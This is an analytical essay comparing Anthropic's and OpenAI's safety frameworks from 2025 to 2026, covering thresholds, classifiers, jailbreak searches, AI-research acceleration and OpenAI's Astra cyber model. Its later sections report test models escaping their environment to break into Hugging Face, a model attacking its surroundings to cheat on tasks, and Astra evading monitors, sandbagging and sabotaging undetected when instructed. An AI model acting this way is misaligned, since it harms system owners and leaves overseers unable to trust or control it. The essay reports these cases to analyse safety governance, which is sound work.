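On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff tested Opus 4 on multi-step virology problems and on designing DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Outside experts also tested it. In one trial, people with access to Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those by people with only the internet.

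Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not claim that the model had done so, and it described the step as precautionary and provisional. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

The safeguards against misuse followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024. Separate AI models called classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block those that could help with weapons. A slower system re-examines conversations afterwards, using a model that needs little computing power to scan for anything suspicious and a stronger one to look more closely. Staff look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers when they find one. Vetted users, such as safety testers, can receive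 looser settings.

The other half of the standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic required a second person's approval for access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

Anthropic kept its promise and, judging by the tests, acted early. But it did not have to give up the launch to do so. It later wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and the case is weak evidence of what it would have done if they had been a year from completion.

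In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk no higher than low.

### The security change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

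Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threshold was about large numbers of people getting unrestricted help, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so guarding against those employees would barely change the risk. For AI research, the danger was a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which does not usually require anyone to steal the model.

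These arguments are reasonable, but most of them would have been just as valid in October 2024, when Anthropic last rewrote the standard. Anthropic made them only when the standard was about to apply. Similarly, Norway's authorities cited the country's low consumption of reindeer meat only when most of the meat was about to exceed the limit.

Anthropic had made a similar change on 31 March 2025, less than two months before releasing Opus 4. In version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, and promised to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. ASL-4 was therefore still largely undefined when the first ASL-3 model went on sale.

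### Models that Anthropic could not rule out

Version 2.1 had also split the threshold for AI research and development (R&D) in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. For a model at the lower level, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what the company had done about it.

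Early models failed the tests, so it was easy to judge that they had not crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4 either, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this doubt, Anthropic did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

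Anthropic's assessment of biological risk had reached a similar point, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the passes did not show that the risk was high either, because someone who answers virology questions well may still fail at laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

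A precautionary determination helps a company decide on safeguards, the first purpose of a threshold, but does much less to persuade others, which was Anthropic's second purpose. Anthropic concluded that a company has a weak argument for asking competitors or Congress to bear large costs if it can say only that it is unsure whether its model is dangerous.

### What version 3.0 withdrew

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

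| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of a dangerous model without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic carries out its own plans and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A strong argument that the developer has contained the risk |
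| Duty to delay | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Main publications | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives two lists of measures for each threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out the first regardless of what other companies do. The second contains its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

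The two lists differ most at the AI research threshold. Anthropic's own plan was to run ambitious research projects on security and keep complete logs of its AI development, which other AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It recommended that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing a model, and controls that would work even against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its requirements for a less capable class of model.

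The rewrite also dropped AI R&D-4, the level that Anthropic had just found hard to rule out. The new research threshold resembled the old higher one. A new threshold for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage served part of AI R&D-4's purpose, and Anthropic noted that adding earlier research thresholds might be sensible in the future.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. The danger to society depends on every developer's models together. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

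Anthropic also gave practical reasons: the evidence at the thresholds was ambiguous, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the highest levels might be impossible for any company to meet alone. The think tank RAND has a security scale for model weights and describes its top level, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

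Employers in radiation protection can't make the collective-action argument, because a worker's dose comes from the plant where they work, and a limit there protects them whatever happens at other plants. A catastrophe caused by AI could come from any developer, so one company's restraint removes only that company's share of the risk. The argument is sound to that extent, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic accepts that the best remedy would be for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

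The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's belief that competitors imitate good practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that influence is as strong as he thinks, a pause might spread too. But he also thinks the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, though being ahead also accelerates the whole field. On that view, a long pause would lose Anthropic some of the influence that was supposed to make the pause worthwhile.

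### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic kept a limited duty to delay, which it set out in an appendix on competitors. The duty applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

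The appendix does not require a delay in a close race against careless competitors. The gap is deliberate, because the collective-action argument is about that situation, but that is also when outsiders would most want some company to stop.

### Risk Reports, the roadmap and outside reviewers

Anthropic offered more information in place of the old promise. Each Risk Report covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

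The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them. It had launched the security research projects by April 2026, and in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. The system was supposed to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the original target date, so the system was finished almost three months early.

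A Risk Report automatically requires external review only if it covers a highly capable model and its redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also require a public or private review of any report. Anthropic began trial reviews before it had to. Its February 2026 report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, in the first trial review, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

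The terms of review have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact anything they wrote, although it redacted nothing. METR had extensive access to private data for a deeper study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which depended on the redacted evidence.

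### Critics and defenders of the change

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports and the roadmap in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but pointed out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything in return. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow.

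An Anthropic employee gave a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee expected some readers to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it had never done so, because it could always revise the policy and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

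The warning was there, but it weakens the defence almost as much as it helps. If the promise always depended on competitors, outsiders had less protection than most of them thought, and Anthropic benefited from that misunderstanding. Ending a promise openly before breaking it has value, but the old promise also had value even if Anthropic might have broken it, because anyone could have compared a release with the stated rule. Outsiders now mostly have to judge how strong an argument is, often without seeing all the evidence.

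Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, although it was already struggling to show that Opus 4.6 had not reached one of them.

### Biology determinations for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. This is essentially the threshold that led to ASL-3 in 2025. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

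Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, in version 3.3. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team with some expertise make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The model must now provide more help, enough to replace the specialist, but harm comparable to COVID-19 is sufficient. It is hard to tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

Since September 2026, Anthropic has judged each of its leading models to be at CB-1, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 records the same judgment for that model. Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In November, it decided that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

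Anthropic sells the Mythos models in two forms, which show what a CB-1 determination now means for customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise that gave specialists 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce unaided, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original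 its ideas were.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was below CB-2 but objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have put it above. This is a serious gap because readers can see that the figure rose from 8.4 days to 15, but cannot tell whether the trigger is at 20 days or 200, or whether the number of days matters at all. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

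### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | At the lower level, a model can fully automate entry-level AI research; at the higher, it can dramatically accelerate progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
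| 3.1, April 2026 | The pace of AI capabilities doubles, which Anthropic now distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in November, when Anthropic applied it. It gives two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet the threshold.

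The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

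Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, and because progress multiplies, the numbers grow quickly. In the policy's own example, a year of ordinary progress brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9-fold progress in one year

9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in two years.

A company that had doubled its rate would therefore make 81-fold progress in a year, not 18-fold. If its computation still grew only threefold, the remaining factor of 27 would have to come from better algorithms, which is equal to three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

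Researchers would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times faster. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and computing power does not grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests the figure might now be about ten, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

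In July Anthropic settled how the threshold applies if progress without AI slows down. If that progress would have fallen to half its old rate and AI restores the old rate, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI starts rapidly improving itself, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

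### The determination of November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before, partly because its best tests no longer separated one model from the next. Early indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration.

METR, which had seen the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. Salt Lake City's iodine total in 1962 went over its supposed limit by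 roughly the same margin, about 1.5%, and no one could measure the underlying quantity that precisely in either case. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

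Some observers thought the company was late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Cotra's summary, that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9, with a possible range up to 3.

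Allowing expectations to count was sensible, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. It has the same defect as Utah's yearly iodine total. Reactor operators also act on projections, but the regulator can inspect their methods. Anthropic's forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing, and Anthropic did not name the future models in the prospectus or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

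### What followed

At a nuclear plant, an emergency declaration triggers a list of actions with deadlines measured in minutes. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. It also covers criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself.

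Anthropic's own plans for this threshold consist of the security research, the logs and their automated review, assessments of Claude's behaviour, the search for jailbreaks, and Risk Reports with outside review. The plans do not include a pause. Anthropic had started or finished several of these measures before November.

It is less clear whether the stricter duties apply, because automatic external review and the commitments about competitors depend on a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic's determination was about its rate of progress and future models. One of those commitments also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, but a delay would require Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

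Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. In the essay published that month, Amodei still described halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing it enough to steer it safely. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

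A pause on general release keeps a new model from the public but does not by itself slow research inside the company, where the danger from automated research begins. It also differs from the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which would have required the company to stop if safeguards were missing. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and the company can decide on the same basis when to resume releases.

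## OpenAI's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready, OpenAI still had a similar promise. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches Critical, the highest capability level, until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused part of the work, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra four weeks later. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable, but it had not published a new version by early December.

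### The framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four fields: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning how well a model could act and keep itself running without people. OpenAI called the boundaries between the levels speculative and said it would refine them.

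OpenAI planned to grade each model twice in each field. Staff would first test a version without safeguards, specially trained for the harmful task if necessary, to find out how dangerous the model could be. They would then run the same tests on the version with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below.

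For example, a model that could attack well-protected systems on its own would score High in cybersecurity. Before releasing it, OpenAI would have had to show that, with safeguards, the model gave attackers no more help than a Medium model, which might halve the time a professional needs for parts of an attack. One possible safeguard was limiting access to trusted users. For a Critical model, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a highly dangerous task unless someone told it to.

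OpenAI also planned to forecast when such models would arrive. Staff were to test models before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computation more than doubled, and report monthly on how the risks were developing. In one of the framework's worked examples, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards can bring it back to High, tightens security against theft and, if it can find qualified auditors, has them check the result before development continues.

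### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels because staff had not used them. It also changed most of the rules for the two remaining levels.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
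| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of High or below with safeguards | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| When OpenAI tests | Throughout training | Before release, and during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
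| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Lower priority |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as having stronger requirements for reducing risk. OpenAI had a good reason to change the condition for release. The old method was to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model, but a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. OpenAI called this method flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately.

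The old condition had the advantage that outsiders could compare a grade with a limit, whereas "sufficiently" has no set value. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

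OpenAI also moved some of the triggers. In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Read literally, that standard is almost impossible to meet, and the 2025 wording, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier. In biology the Critical trigger became harder to meet. A model that enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon was Critical in 2023 but would be only High under the 2025 version.

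OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards it would need for models at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that gap at the time. The instruction to halt development was a stopgap. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. Anthropic had likewise left ASL-4 largely undefined.

### Persuasion

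Under OpenAI's 2023 thresholds, a model rated High for persuasion if it could change minds as effectively as a leader who sways a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in 2025, after adopting five criteria for the dangers it would track. A danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed a society-wide response. It would still prohibit people from using its products for political campaigning and investigate influence operations.

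Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the old definition of Critical.

The removal is easier to defend for ordinary propaganda, which usually works slowly and can be answered by other people. But the 2023 framework also warned that a Critical model could extract secrets and serve as a weapon for controlling nations, and those harms could be severe and quick. OpenAI could have kept the Critical level and dropped the lower ones. The timing also invites suspicion, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o and o1, two of its main models of 2024, at Medium for persuasion. The old rule would have barred OpenAI from releasing a model that rated one level higher with its safeguards on.

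### If a competitor releases a dangerous model

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

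The clause uses much the same reasoning as Anthropic's collective-action argument. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking them in ChatGPT prevents less harm. The clause's weak point is its comparison with the competitor, because a developer with no safeguards sets a very low standard. The duty to announce the change is more useful, since it would let outsiders see when OpenAI was relying on the clause. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra.

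The Safety Advisory Group may also consider competitors' systems whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that it has done so, so competitors' systems can influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

### High ratings in biology and cybersecurity

A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the threshold the same as AI improves. If staff compared each new model with the best AI already on sale, every step would look small, even if together the steps had made a weapon much easier to build.

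In June 2025, as its models approached this level, OpenAI announced plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. The decision was precautionary, like Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used automatic monitors to check conversations about biology.

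In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach High in this field. As safeguards, OpenAI trained this and later models to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to check users' requests and the models' answers, and looked for abuse afterwards.

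Within about a week of the launch, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this and told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The wording of OpenAI's framework can make disputes about compliance hard to settle. For a model at High in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. But its description of the risk links a model bypassing OpenAI's controls to "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework could therefore mean that every model at High in cybersecurity needs the misalignment safeguards,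 or that only a model with this autonomy does. The outside commentary of 2025 listed these safeguards as "probably" required.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Astra, which was already in development, was not involved, but OpenAI began to worry about it while still dealing with the break-in.

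On the night of 6 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It had also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

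OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI did not give the dates. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

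OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements took effect. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. It wrote in the same announcement that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

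OpenAI took 26 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding. Anthropic did not establish in 2025 whether Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold. OpenAI also reported great expense and delays to its research, whereas Anthropic had its safeguards ready on launch day. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

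### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI used both automated tests and expert assessments to evaluate Astra. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and in the process found and used two undisclosed flaws. In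 the expert assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

This is strong evidence that Astra could attack well-protected software, but weaker evidence for "many" systems and "all severity levels", because the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have kept other results private or chosen the stricter level when in doubt. Its framework provides for "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand that suggest a model has reached a level, but OpenAI published none with these results.

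Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for a similar omission in its biology assessment. The omission matters less for Astra, because OpenAI declared that the model had reached the level. A company that keeps its trigger score private can more easily decide, wrongly, each time that the latest result is not quite enough.

### The safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably, applied stricter rules to risky accounts and tracked suspicious requests across conversations. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more people access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

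On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% could still add up. If ten attempts were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and someone who gets one answer still has much to do to complete an attack. But given this figure, OpenAI needed classifiers and access limits as well as refusals.

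To guard against unauthorised action, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within the limits people set for it and used automatic monitors to check its reasoning and actions. OpenAI also drew on the Hugging Face incident to design a test that gave models a chance to cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believed that the safeguards it was already using in its public products would have prevented the incident.

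OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra had more control than Sol over what appeared in its written reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

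The two findings are hard to separate, because fewer flags may mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But OpenAI did not say how well the monitors had to perform, so readers cannot tell how poor a result would have delayed the release.

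### Effects of the incident and effects of the threshold

The break-in and the suspicion about Astra came within weeks of each other, and news reports often treated OpenAI's response to the two as a single event. OpenAI's own accounts make it possible to match most of the measures to one or the other.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| An immediate stop to research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
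| The two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident, though OpenAI's August account also cites Astra |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The incident |
| The pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | The threshold |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, even outside training and tests | The threshold |
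| The hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limits on access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities | The threshold |

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it said it was slowing down because of both the incident and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The incident was probably the main cause, because the later account is more specific and the pause also covered models other than Astra. OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

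The threshold affected how OpenAI worked on Astra and who could use it. Its effect on the release date is harder to estimate, because OpenAI had not announced one. The company would have had to secure its research systems that summer even without the threshold, and that work alone might have delayed Astra for part of August.

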